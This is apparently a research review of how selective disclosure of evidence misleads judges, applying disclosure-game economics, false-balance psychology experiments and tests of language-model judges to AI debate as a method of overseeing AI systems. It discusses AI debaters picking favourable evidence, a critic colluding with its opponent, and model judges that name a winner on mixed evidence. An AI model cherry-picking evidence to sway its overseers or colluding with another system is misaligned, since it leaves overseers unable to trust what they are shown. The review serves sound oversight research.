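### Requiring senders to use the whole budget

Governments often respond to concealment by making disclosure compulsory, as when a city requires restaurants to display their hygiene grades. In the urn game, the equivalent rule would make senders show exactly K balls, the maximum allowed. With 10 or 50 draws, senders already showed 95% to 100% of that number, so the rule would change very little. They could still choose which balls to show, just as the owner of a bad hotel could meet a quota of reviews by picking favourable ones.

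The rule has more effect when N equals K, but it doesn't always help. It stops senders from hiding bad balls, but also stops deception-averse senders from withholding good ones to signal a yellow urn. Farina and colleagues estimate that it would slightly lower the senders' informativeness, from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three. They also simulated the effect on actual receivers in the one-ball game. Informativeness stayed at 0.32 if receivers interpreted the balls as before, and rose to 0.34 if the rule made their average guesses correct.

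Farina and colleagues discuss three policies that target selection. In one, a regulator could specify which information senders must disclose, as when a recruiter asks about particular parts of a candidate's work history. This shrinks the effective pool that senders choose from, which can raise or lower informativeness. With one ball shown, cutting the pool from ten to four would raise predicted informativeness from 0.45 to about 0.59, but cutting it further to one would lower it to 0.48.

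The regulator could instead raise K, which always helps in the model but requires more of the receiver's attention. Where attention is scarce, senders could supply a summary of all their evidence, as food companies do on nutrition labels. A summary loses detail, and someone has to verify it. A ban on selection would be hard to enforce, since any single set of favourable items might have arisen by chance. An enforcer would need proof of the sender's intent or a long series of its disclosures.

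### When the judge does not know the size of the pool

All the calculations so far assume that the receiver knows N, but the reader of a brochure usually does not. Milgrom suggested studying this case by making N a random number that the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue it.

Uncertainty about the pool can stop unravelling even when there is no disclosure budget. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) traces this finding to a 1985 model by Dye, in which some senders have no evidence and others can pretend to have none. Suppose the inspector has visited only half of the hotels, chosen at random, and an owner cannot prove that no inspection took place. Some brochures without a score now come from uninspected hotels, whose average quality is 3, so owners with a 1 or a 2 can hide among them. Guests should expect a quality of about 2.57 from a hotel that prints no score.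 Owners with a 1 or a 2 therefore do better by leaving out their scores, while owners with a 3 or more still print theirs.

Uncertainty about how many items the sender had has a similar effect on selected evidence. Suppose a sender in the urn game had either one ball or 50, with equal probability, and the receiver saw an A. The receiver's best guess is 0.57, but it would be 0.82 if the receiver knew the sender had one ball and 0.50 if the receiver knew the sender had 50. A sender with one ball would therefore like to prove that there were no others. If all senders could prove the size of their pools, unravelling would apply to pool size as well, because a receiver would take silence about the number as a sign that it was large. But proving that no further items exist is usually much harder than proving that a particular item is genuine.

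Farina and colleagues show that their main predictions still hold in a simple version of the model where the receiver does not know N. Di Tillio and colleagues find that a little uncertainty about N does not reverse any benefit of selection, but that larger uncertainty tends to harm the decision-maker. With Gumbel noise, any uncertainty is harmful because the decision-maker no longer knows how much to subtract from the highest observation. They leave the general effect of uncertainty about N as an open problem. A decision-maker who does not suspect selection fares worst when N is very large, because the best observation is then almost always high enough for acceptance, and the decision-maker does no better than with no evidence.

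Jiang analyses a sender who has less freedom to choose. A new hedge fund trades privately for some weeks before it opens to outside investors, who do not know when trading began. Each week's return is either high or low. The manager chooses where the published record starts but must include every week from then on. With a complete record, the investors' estimate would depend only on the number of high weeks minus the number of low ones, so one might expect the manager to start the record where this difference is greatest.

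Suppose the weekly returns, from oldest to newest, were low, low, high, low, high, high. Highs outnumber lows by two in both the last two weeks and the last four. Jiang shows that the manager will publish at least the last four. Managers who have traded for only two or three weeks cannot produce a four-week record, so investors would think less of a manager who showed only two. This result holds in equilibria where managers disclose everything whenever they lose nothing by it and investors take any unexpected disclosure at face value.

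The manager may even publish weeks that make the record look worse. For some managers, every possible starting point gives more low weeks than high ones. If they all published nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a manager with only slightly more low weeks than high would do better to publish everything. In equilibrium, some of these managers therefore publish unflattering records, and investors treat those records no worse than an empty one. However long the published record is, investors cannot rule out that the manager left out earlier losses.

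## When an opposing side corrects the selection and when it does not

A hotel owner who picks ten of 1,000 reviews for a brochure leaves out 990, but a critic with their own page can print some of those. This is the main reason to expect more from debate than from consultancy. If a review would turn readers against the hotel, the owner has a reason to hide it and the critic has a reason to print it. With no limit on space, the owner prints all 900 favourable reviews and the critic prints all 100 complaints. The reader then sees all the reviews and doesn't need to think about why each side chose the ones it did.

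### Opposed interests without a disclosure budget

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need competition, because scepticism towards a single party can be enough. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, even a naive decision-maker can reach the decision that full information would support.

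Suppose both parties know all the evidence, but the decision-maker has seen only part of it and settled on the wrong figure. The full evidence supports a higher or lower figure, and one of the two parties wants the figure to move in that direction. That party can move it by showing all the evidence. A misleading record therefore cannot persist in equilibrium, and the decision-maker only has to read the evidence correctly once all of it is shown.

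A limit on disclosure blocks the last step of this argument. If each side can print only ten reviews, the owner of the hotel with 900 good reviews and 100 bad ones cannot show all 1,000, though they would gladly do so. The argument also requires honest, knowledgeable parties. Vaccari (2023) gives two conditions for relying on opposed senders: they must be well informed, and they must face a deterrent strong enough to prevent misreporting.

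### When evidence is cheaper to find for the side it favours

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, found a similar result for a jury that is both naive and prejudiced. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, explains their model of a civil case with a coin whose chance of heads represents the defendant's liability. Each party can flip the coin as often as it likes, at a constant cost per flip. The plaintiff reports only heads, and the defendant reports only tails. The jury treats the reported flips as a random sample and combines them with its prior belief. In the numerical examples, the jury's estimate is still correct. Froeb and Kobayashi's result is conditional on both litigants choosing to produce evidence.

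Hotel reviews illustrate why this works. Suppose 90% of a hotel's reviews are favourable, and the owner and the critic each search by reading reviews at random. On average, the owner reads about 1.1 reviews to find a favourable one, while the critic reads ten to find a complaint. Each stops when finding another useful review would take more effort than it is worth to them.

Let p be the true support share, h the number of favourable reviews printed and t the number of complaints. The reader's prior acts like a favourable reviews and b complaints already seen, so with N = a + b + h + t, the reader's estimate is (a + h)/N. One more favourable review raises this by about (b + t)/N², and one more complaint lowers it by about (a + h)/N². If reading one review costs c, and moving the estimate from 0 to 1 is worth S to either side, they stop when

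S(b + t)/N² = c/p and S(a + h)/N² = c/(1 − p).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (a + h)/(b + t) = p/(1 − p), so the reader's estimate equals p. The prior drops out because each side adjusts to it. Suppose S equals the cost of reading 1,000 reviews. If the reader starts as though they had seen two favourable reviews and eight complaints, the owner prints 79 favourable reviews and the critic prints one complaint. If the reader starts with eight favourable reviews and two complaints, the owner prints 73 and the critic seven. Both readers end with 81 favourable reviews out of 90, or 90%.

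The result no longer holds if the reader is prejudiced enough. A reader who starts with two favourable reviews and 18 complaints is already so hostile that the critic gains too little from searching and prints nothing. The owner prints about 107 reviews, and the reader's estimate stops at 86%.

A disclosure budget does much more damage. With a balanced prior of one review each way, the owner would like to print 80 reviews and the critic eight. If neither may print more than ten, the owner stops at ten. With less praise to offset each complaint, the critic now finds it worthwhile to print ten as well, and the reader's estimate returns to 50%.

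The difference in search effort may also be missing from a debate between AI systems. Once both systems have read the entire pool, producing another complaint takes the critic no more effort than producing another compliment takes the owner. If every item takes both sides the same effort, the right-hand sides of the two equations are equal and the estimate is 50% for any pool large enough to supply both debaters.

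Botelho reports that in 2000 Farmer and Pecorino revisited the result in its own legal setting with a different form of jury bias, and found that competition no longer removed the bias and could even make it worse. The hotel example shows how a bias might survive. If the reader counts every complaint twice, the owner and the critic still print reviews in the true ratio of 9 to 1, but the reader takes it for 4.5 to 1 and estimates 82% instead of 90%.

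One or both sides may also choose not to take part. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011) models two parties who can misrepresent evidence to an arbiter at a cost. In equilibrium, they never both testify. A party testifies when the evidence strongly favours it, and neither testifies when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected.

### Exposure tied to individual items

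Cao and Sun study a way to correct the selection by organising how evidence is displayed, which works even if showing evidence costs nothing and the judge is naive. In their running example, a panel presents studies of a policy's effect. Two research organisations own the studies, one hoping for a high estimate and the other for a low one. The panel cannot force either organisation to publish a study, but it can decide how prominent each study will be if its owner releases it.

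Before anyone knows the results, the panel registers every study, records its owner and gives it a weight in the judge's average, called its exposure. The panel also divides the total exposure between the two organisations. Once the results arrive, each organisation can release or withhold its own studies but cannot alter them or invent new ones. If it withholds a study, it loses that study's exposure and cannot transfer it to a study with a better result. The judge averages the released results by exposure, together with a fixed starting value that has very little weight, and infers nothing from a study's absence.

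Adding a result to an average raises it only if the result is above the average. The high side therefore releases every result above the judge's current figure, and the low side releases every result below it. These choices in turn determine the figure. Cao and Sun prove that for any finite set of studies all equilibria lead to the same figure, c, where the two sides pull equally hard. If the starting value is ignored, the condition is

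sum of weight × (result − c) over the high side's results above c = sum of weight × (c − result) over the low side's results below c.

In their example of nines and fours, a fifth of the observations are nines and the true average is 5. Suppose each side owns 100 observations drawn from this population, all with the same exposure. The high side releases its nines, about 20 of them, and the low side releases its fours, about 80. The pulls balance when 20 × (9 − c) = 80 × (c − 4), which gives c = 5. The judge sees 20 nines and 80 fours and correctly averages them to 5.

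The figure is right because each side shows about as many observations of a kind as the other withholds. The high side withholds 80 fours and the low side shows 80, so the released observations together look like one complete set of 100. The low side has four times as many entries as the high side, which makes the display look lopsided. If a moderator evened up the number of entries to be fair, the wrong answer of 6.5 would return.

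The judge's figure also depends on how exposure is divided, and would rise to about 6.1 if the high side had three quarters of it. Equal exposure is always right if both sides draw from the same population, but it can be wrong if they draw from different ones. Cao and Sun give an example where the true effect is either 4 or 6, and the side with the more widely scattered estimates depends on which value is true. With equal exposure, the judge's figure is then 4.3 or 5.7. If the effect has an 80% chance of being 6, the best fixed division gives the high side 61% of the exposure, which reduces the expected squared error by about a third but cannot eliminate it.

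### Why free reassignment leaves only the extremes

Now suppose each side keeps its entire share of exposure however few items it releases. When the judge's figure is 5, a high side with tied exposure gains by releasing a 6, because the 6 brings its own weight. With free reassignment, the 6 would take weight away from the side's nines. Each side does best to release only its most extreme observation, or several that are equally extreme. In large pools the judge's figure becomes

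high side's share × highest possible value + low side's share × lowest possible value.

With equal shares, the judge's estimate is (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. The formula does not include how often each value occurs. If 1% of observations were nines, the true average would be 4.05, and if 99% were, it would be 8.95, but the judge would reach 6.5 in both cases. Cao and Sun show that when both sides draw from one population with fixed highest and lowest values, the judge's expected squared error is at least the variance of the truth under the prior. So a judge who ignored the evidence and guessed the prior average would do at least as well.

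Near the tied arrangement, a little reassignment does only a little harm. In another of Cao and Sun's examples, observations lie between 0 and 1 and the true average is 2/3 or 1/3. If the sides can reassign a tenth of their unused exposure, the judge's figure moves from 0.667 to about 0.662 in the first case and from 0.333 to about 0.338 in the second. Cao and Sun prove this kind of result for small amounts of reassignment and do not claim that the harm grows steadily with the amount.

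An extreme value can still be informative when it depends on the truth, as the highest of ten noisy ratings does. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that relies on the difference between the parties' most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who uses the sample average. The parties have better information, but the investigator is impartial, and neither method is always better.

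An opposing side can also fail to cancel bias when the parties choose how to interpret the evidence. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) analyses a court that chooses between two parties' models of the evidence but cannot perfectly tell which model is more likely to have generated that evidence. A more extreme model is less likely to win but pays more if it does. The court's decisions are therefore biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. This bias disappears as the evidence grows or the court becomes better at comparing the models.

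Cao and Sun do not discuss debates between AI systems, so treating a debate's word limit as exposure that can be freely reassigned is an inference from their model. A debate resembles the model in that a debater who skips a weak item can spend the words on a stronger one. It differs in that a debater with room for ten items will show the best ten instead of the best one, and the judge may add up the items instead of averaging them. These differences do not help the reader of the 900/100 brochure, who still sees ten equally strong reviews on each side.

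### Ninety reviews against ten

In a hotel version of the tied rule, someone other than the owner and the critic picks 200 of the 1,000 reviews at random and assigns 100 to each side. Each side may print or withhold its own reviews but cannot replace them. Because 900 of the 1,000 reviews are favourable and 100 are complaints, the owner receives about 90 favourable reviews and prints them, while the critic receives about ten complaints and prints those. The estimates below are for a naive reader who treats the printed reviews as a random sample.

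| Reviews for / against | Owner prints | Critic prints | Reader's estimate of support share | Estimate when each side picks any ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | about 90 | about 10 | about 90% | 50% |
| 550 / 450 | about 55 | about 45 | about 55% | 50% |
| 100 / 900 | about 10 | about 90 | about 10% | 50% |

The reader's estimate varies with the assignment, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points for the 900/100 pool and 3.2 for the 550/450 pool. Because the two sides receive equal numbers of reviews, the side that prints more is always the side that most of the 200 assigned reviews favour. For the 550/450 hotel, the 200 have about a 5% chance of containing more complaints than compliments, in which case the printed reviews favour the wrong side.

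The rule also works for a judge who adds up log-odds. If each review has a strength of 0.1, the 90 favourable reviews and ten complaints give 9 − 1 = +8, compared with +80 from the full pool. The 550/450 pool gives +1 instead of +10. Both totals have the right sign and are a tenth of the full-pool totals because each side was assigned a tenth of its reviews.

This also holds on average when reviews differ in strength. When ten of the critic's 100 complaints had a strength of 0.3, letting each side choose ten reviews left the reader at −2, although the full evidence was +78. Under the tied rule, the critic receives on average one of these strong complaints and nine ordinary ones, so the reader ends at about 9 − 1.2 = +7.8.

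Random assignment works poorly when a single item is decisive. If the pool contains one health inspector's order to close the hotel, the critic has only a 10% chance of receiving it among their 100 items. Otherwise, the owner receives it and withholds it, or neither side receives it. A critic free to choose from the entire pool would show it every time. Tied exposure therefore works better for claims that depend on how many items point each way, and free choice works better for claims that one item can settle.

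### What the tied rule requires

The list of items in the pool has to be fixed before anyone chooses what to show. In Cao and Sun's panel, each entry accepts only the authenticated result of its own study, and only once, so an organisation cannot repost a result, split it into several entries or substitute another study. Arguments don't come in natural units as hotel reviews do, so a debater who wrote the entries could turn one good argument into ten. Someone other than the debaters would have to draw up the list.

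The model also allows only the organisation that owns a result to release it, although both may know every result. If the hotel's critic could replace assigned reviews with complaints from elsewhere in the pool, they could fill all 100 places, because the pool contains exactly 100 complaints. The owner would also fill 100 places, and the reader's estimate would return to 50%. Each side could harmlessly print reviews from the other's assigned 100 if this didn't use up its own places, but the reader would have twice as much to read. The owner would print the 90 compliments that the critic withheld, the critic would print the ten complaints that the owner withheld, and all 200 reviews would appear.

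For one side to correct the other's selection, the two must want opposite things. Cao and Sun assume that one always prefers a higher figure and the other a lower one. If the critic secretly worked for the owner, the reader would see 90 favourable reviews and no complaints. A debate's zero-sum scoring sets the two sides against each other over the verdict, but not over facts that affect both answers equally. In a debate about which of two hotels is better, neither advocate gains by mentioning that both hotels are beside the same noisy road, although a traveller deciding whether to visit the town would want to know.

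Cao and Sun find that the judge's figure in large pools is the same whether or not the advocates see each other's evidence, as long as each side learns the truth from its own observations as they accumulate. They prove this for advocates whose payoff rises or falls in direct proportion to the judge's figure.

A judge who tries to allow for blanks in the evidence can make the estimate worse. Cao and Sun consider a judge who gives each blank a neutral value. In the 900/100 hotel, the reader would see 90 compliments, ten complaints and 100 blanks. Counting each blank as half a compliment gives (90 + 50)/200, or 70%. But each blank on the owner's side is a withheld complaint, and each blank on the critic's side is a withheld compliment, so the correct figure is (90 + 90)/200, or 90%. If the evidence varies in strength, however, a judge who interprets blanks this way could change what the advocates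 want to show, and the proofs do not cover that case.

Cao and Sun find that, with equal exposure and a common population, selection increases the variance of the naive judge's estimate compared with full disclosure, even when the estimate is right on average. In large pools, the increase multiplied by the number of observations equals the variance of the observations' distances from the truth. For observations spread evenly between 0 and 1, selection raises the variance of the estimate by 25%. For the 900/100 hotel, reading all 200 assigned reviews would reduce the standard deviation of the estimate from 2.5 points to 1.9. For the 550/450 hotel, it would reduce it only from 3.2 to 3.1. When the two sides draw from different populations, selection can occasionally make the estimate more precise, if one side withholds unfavourable observations that vary very widely.

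Cao and Sun assume an institution that cannot compel disclosure. An overseer of AI systems often can, and might instead read 100 reviews chosen at random. For the 550/450 hotel, the standard deviation of the estimate would be 4.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the roughly 100 reviews printed under the tied rule. Debate gives the more precise estimate because the debaters sort 200 reviews, though the reader sees only half of them. But the random sample remains reliable even if the critic is lazy or colludes with the owner.

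## How people and language models read a balanced selection

If the hotel brochure, with its ten reviews from each side, also stated the full split of 900 to 100, a reader who only wanted to know the share of reviews on each side could ignore the 20 printed reviews, because the count already includes them. Psychologists have tested whether people can ignore examples in this way, mainly out of concern about the news.

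False balance means giving equal space to positions with very unequal support. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, calls climate change the most prominent case. About 97% of scientific reports support the claim that people are warming the planet, but many news stories quote somebody who denies it. A reporter can correct this by giving the minority view less space, but the rules of a debate between two AI systems normally give both answers equal space, regardless of how much evidence supports each.

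### Film reviews with the full count in view

Koehler ran three similar experiments on film reviews with 796 Americans recruited online. Each person estimated the scores of ten unnamed films from 2013 on Metacritic, a website that combines critics' reviews into a single rating out of 100. Critics had largely praised five of the films and were divided over the other five. For every film, a table gave the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. A control group saw only the table. The balance group also saw an excerpt from the film's most positive review and one from its most negative, labelled as such, so they knew how the excerpts had been chosen.

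The excerpts made people slightly worse at telling the praised films from the divisive ones. Koehler measured this by taking the gap between each person's average ratings for the two kinds of film and dividing it by the standard deviation of that person's ratings. In the table, the effect size d is the difference between the control and balance groups on this measure, in standard deviations, and the gaps are in points on the 100-point scale.

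| Experiment | People analysed, all groups | Gap in control group | Gap in balance group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 184 | 35.4 | 34.3 | 0.29 |
| 1b | 275 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 0.35 |
| 1c | 281 | 35.1 | 30.5 | 0.59 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.29 means that about 61% of the control group separated the films better than the average person in the balance group, and a d of 0.59 means that about 72% did. In the first two experiments, the difference barely reached significance and was about a point or less on the original scale. The balance group's estimates were also further from the true scores in the first experiment, but this difference was not significant in the other two.

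The effect was larger in experiment 1c, where Koehler asked people to rate each excerpt before they rated the film so that they could not skip the excerpts. This is a bad sign for debate, where the judge is supposed to attend closely to what each side presents.

Afterwards, the participants in 1c rated how much the critics had agreed across all ten films. The average was 2.53 in the balance group and 3.63 in the control group. Another group, which had seen two typical excerpts per film instead of two extreme ones, averaged 4.48. All three groups had seen the same tables. This is by far the largest effect in the film experiments, but some people may have thought the question was about the excerpts, which did conflict in the balance group.

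### Economists on a carbon tax

Koehler then used a panel of economists whom the University of Chicago regularly surveys on policy questions. Of 402 new participants, 393 gave complete answers. Each read one statement and saw what percentage of the panel agreed, was uncertain or disagreed:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
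| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant median wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

The balance group also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On the carbon tax, the supporter wrote that the case was as clear as economics gets, while the opponent wrote that a large enough tax was not feasible worldwide. The page showed one silhouette of a person beside each comment, even though 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed.

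Participants rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members shared an opinion, and predicted how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement. The percentages were enough to answer the last two questions. For the carbon tax, two members would share an opinion about 87% of the time, and 18 or 19 of 20 similar economists should agree. For the minimum wage, the figures are about 35% and seven or eight.

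People who had read the comments distinguished less sharply between the statements with broad agreement and the divided ones. Almost all of the change came from the statements with broad agreement, where they saw less consensus than the control group did. They were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Both effects are modest. On the combined measure of perceived agreement, the interaction between comments and consensus accounted for about 3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

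The comments significantly affected the ratings of agreement and the estimates for two random members, but not the predictions for 20 economists (p = 0.107). Of the three tasks, that prediction is the closest to reading a number off the table. Asking a judge for a proportion may therefore protect better against a misleading selection than asking for an impression, although Koehler did not set out to test this.

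Putting the percentages before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement, but the order of the comments affected views on policy. People rated the case for relying on the economists at 3.25 out of 5 when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the opponent's came first.

### Why a correct count does not fully protect the reader

Koehler considers four explanations. One is that people know somebody selected the comments but do not discount them enough. In an older experiment he cites, people watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and generalised from him to other guards, although they knew the interviewers had picked him for his cruelty. Receivers in the urn experiment likewise discounted selected balls, but not enough.

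Another explanation is that two opposed comments lead people to divide the possibilities into two halves, which pulls their estimates towards 50%. Or the disagreement may make people feel unsure, so they avoid extreme answers. The last possibility, known as dilution, is that two comments that cancel out act as irrelevant information, which weakens the influence of relevant information.

His experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The only evidence against any of them concerns dilution. Two typical excerpts should also have diluted the table, but they did less harm than two extreme ones. This evidence is weak because the group with typical excerpts did not differ significantly from the balance group.

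The explanations imply different remedies. If people drift towards the middle because they see two sides of equal size, showing comments in proportion to their support should help. Cao and Sun's rule does this when it leads to 90 favourable reviews and ten complaints. If the cause is a vague sense of conflict, it might be enough to remind people that someone chose the comments because they disagree with each other. Koehler proposes testing both remedies.

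### Do statements about the weight of evidence repair the effect?

A weight-of-evidence statement tells the audience where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. The BBC, NPR and other broadcasters advise journalists to include one. Koehler's tables are an unusually exact example. In earlier studies that he reviews, such statements reduced the influence of false balance, but vaguer ones, such as a remark that an expert held a minority view, did not always remove it. In one of those studies, figures on the supposed link between vaccines and autism worked better beside a photograph of one or more scientists from the majority.

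Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021, in print 2022) ran three experiments on climate change. People who read a contrarian view perceived less consensus among experts, even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. According to Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, participants gave less weight to climate change deniers when the researchers emphasised the broad agreement among experts.

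These statements help, but nothing here shows that they remove the effect completely. Koehler's participants had the most precise statement possible, and a small distortion remained. The balance group still rated the praised films more than 30 points above the divisive ones, which they could hardly have done from one glowing and one hostile excerpt per film. Koehler had no group that saw the excerpts without the table, so his experiments cannot measure how much the table helped.

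Disclosing a count therefore seems useful in a debate, even if the judge uses it imperfectly, as long as an opponent can refute a false count.

### Model judges with both sides in view

Many debate experiments and training runs use a language model as the judge. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested how such judges treat mixed evidence, using 285 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. Each judge read a claim with the evidence that annotators had gathered, and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The annotators had marked 150 of the claims as conflicting, a category that also covers cherry-picked claims.

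One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but made an exception for long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu found the same kind of error in four newer models, which judged individually:

| Judge | One-sided verdicts on conflicting claims | The same with a neutral prompt | One-sided verdicts on claims with insufficient evidence |
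|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The standard prompt strongly encouraged the judges to answer "conflicting". It listed when to give this answer, told them not to treat a mixed case as a refutation, and gave three worked examples. With the neutral prompt, which only named and briefly explained the four answers, the judges gave one-sided verdicts on about six in ten conflicting claims. The last column uses the standard prompt and covers only 35 claims.

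Xu then asked each model in a fresh conversation whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra had given one-sided verdicts on 44 claims with conflicting evidence, and it now recognised the conflict in 29 of them. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Among claims that these two models had correctly judged one-sided, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% respectively. The test was unreliable for the other two models because they often missed conflicts they had reported in their own verdicts.

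Making the models list the evidence on each side before deciding helped three of the four, but most of the errors remained. GPT-5.6 Terra gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, but it also wrongly described 11 more one-sided claims as conflicting. Confidence is little help in spotting the errors, since the earlier panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it correctly took one.

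These error rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, which Xu could not confirm. Two reviewers independently checked 20 claims and chose the same label for only ten, and they never both labeled the same claim as conflicting. Some of the supposed errors may therefore be reasonable verdicts.

The models made the opposite mistake from Koehler's participants, who saw too much disagreement in a lopsided panel. Xu's judges saw all the evidence, so the experiment does not test whether a model suspects that something is missing. It suggests that a model can recognise that a record is mixed and still name a winner. A judge that tends to do this would do poorly with a brochure containing ten equally strong reviews on each side, because the correct response is often to decline to decide.

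### Model judges without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared how the same judges assessed a text with and without the document it should agree with. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

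The main comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Without the document, the most expensive model did hardly any better than the cheapest, though it costs 10 to 17 times as much.

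Without the source document, judges also wrongly flagged 43% of supported claims, compared with 15% when they had it. They failed to recognise which claims they could not check, although they did not simply accept whatever they read.

Another experiment comes closer to selective disclosure. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged sentences from news summaries, and Kumar and colleagues varied whether it saw the original article, a correct summary written by a person, or both. With the article alone, its balanced accuracy was 0.769. Adding the correct summary reduced this to 0.618, and the share of sound sentences that it wrongly flagged rose from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think that the judge treated the summary as a complete list of what the article supported, even though it could also see the article, and so rejected true sentences that the summary left out. This result is less secure than the main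 comparison because scoring relied on a second model to match complaints with errors. The effect also reversed on questions with a single correct answer.

A judge may still need only a small part of the evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw everything. With the smaller selection, its false complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. But these sentences were selected for closeness to the claim, whether or not they supported it, while a debater would favor sentences that help their side. Most of these errors also concern a particular statement that a few sentences can settle, whereas three reviews out of 1,000 cannot establish what share of the reviews support a claim.

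All three authors work for the company Hosho. They report that most of the numerical predictions they derived from their theory failed, but the gap between judges who had the document and those who didn't does not depend on that theory.

### When all the relevant evidence is missing

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested judges using two packets of evidence for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. One packet mixed the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims on related topics. The other contained only the passages written for other claims, so a careful judge should normally have answered that there was not enough information.

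The judges gave far fewer definite verdicts when the evidence was withheld. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 gave a definite verdict on 203 claims with the full packet and on 43 without the evidence. The 27-billion-parameter version did so on 146 and 21. Most of the verdicts given without the evidence were correct (27 of 43 and 17 of 21), so the models may have relied on knowledge from training, or a supposedly unrelated passage may have been relevant to the claim.

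The larger model also declined more often when the evidence was there, so its lower figure does not mean that it was better at spotting gaps. In the full condition, it was right on 156 claims, compared with 186 for the smaller model. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models they tested differed in how readily they decided, not in how well they told sufficient evidence from insufficient.

They also tried a procedure with opposing roles. An advocate quotes evidence for or against the claim, a challenger looks for counter-evidence, and an auditor checks each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. With the smaller model in every role, the procedure reached a verdict on 38 of the claims that had no evidence, which is not reliably different from the single judge's 43. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet included a passage, written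 about an unrelated news story, that mentioned a prank website called React 365. The advocate and the challenger both quoted it as a refutation, and the auditor agreed.

Any careful reader would notice that a packet of passages is about other subjects, but would see nothing wrong with ten genuine reviews of the right hotel. The 43 and 21 failures therefore probably understate how often these judges would miss a favourable selection.

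### From reading to cross-examination

In most of these studies, a judge reads a page once and answers. Nobody questions the economist who opposes the carbon tax or tells Xu's models that they have overlooked half of the evidence. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to do both, so the error rates above do not apply directly.

Cross-examination should help most with cases like the second floor of the house. An opponent who has read the three passages can quote the price range, and the judges in that study did much better once they had the source. It could also help when a judge notices a conflict but leaves it out of the verdict, although listing both sides first had limited benefit, so a reminder may not be enough. The roles that Pavlíček and colleagues tested are weak guides to the effect of cross-examination because they weren't trained to win, and they all worked from the same packet,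 so none could supply the missing evidence.

It is less clear whether debate would correct false balance. The supporter of the carbon tax could reply that only one economist in 50 shares the opponent's view, but Koehler's participants already had that figure and did not fully take it into account. Repeating the figure and explaining why it matters might help, but Koehler suspects that a video of two experts debating would distort people's impressions more than two written comments did. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* found that rhetoric designed to play on people's biases shifted verdicts towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

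Direct evidence has to come from experiments that measure how accurately judges decide after a full debate.

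## Debate experiments in which the judge sees part of the material

In several experiments, the debaters could see a whole picture or story, while the judge saw only the parts they revealed, which ranged from less than 1% to about 11% of the material. Judges often did better after a debate than with one adviser, but most of the questions could be answered from a few well-chosen pieces.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

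Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018 with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each picture has 784 pixels, most of them black background. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke. It identified the right digit out of ten in 59.4% of new pictures. A second judge, trained on four pixels, was right for 48.2%.

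Two players who could see the whole picture then debated before each judge, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing one stroke pixel each until the judge had seen six or four pixels, and the judge could not ask for more. The judge picked whichever of the two claimed digits its network rated higher. The players were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge's network, so they played close to optimally.

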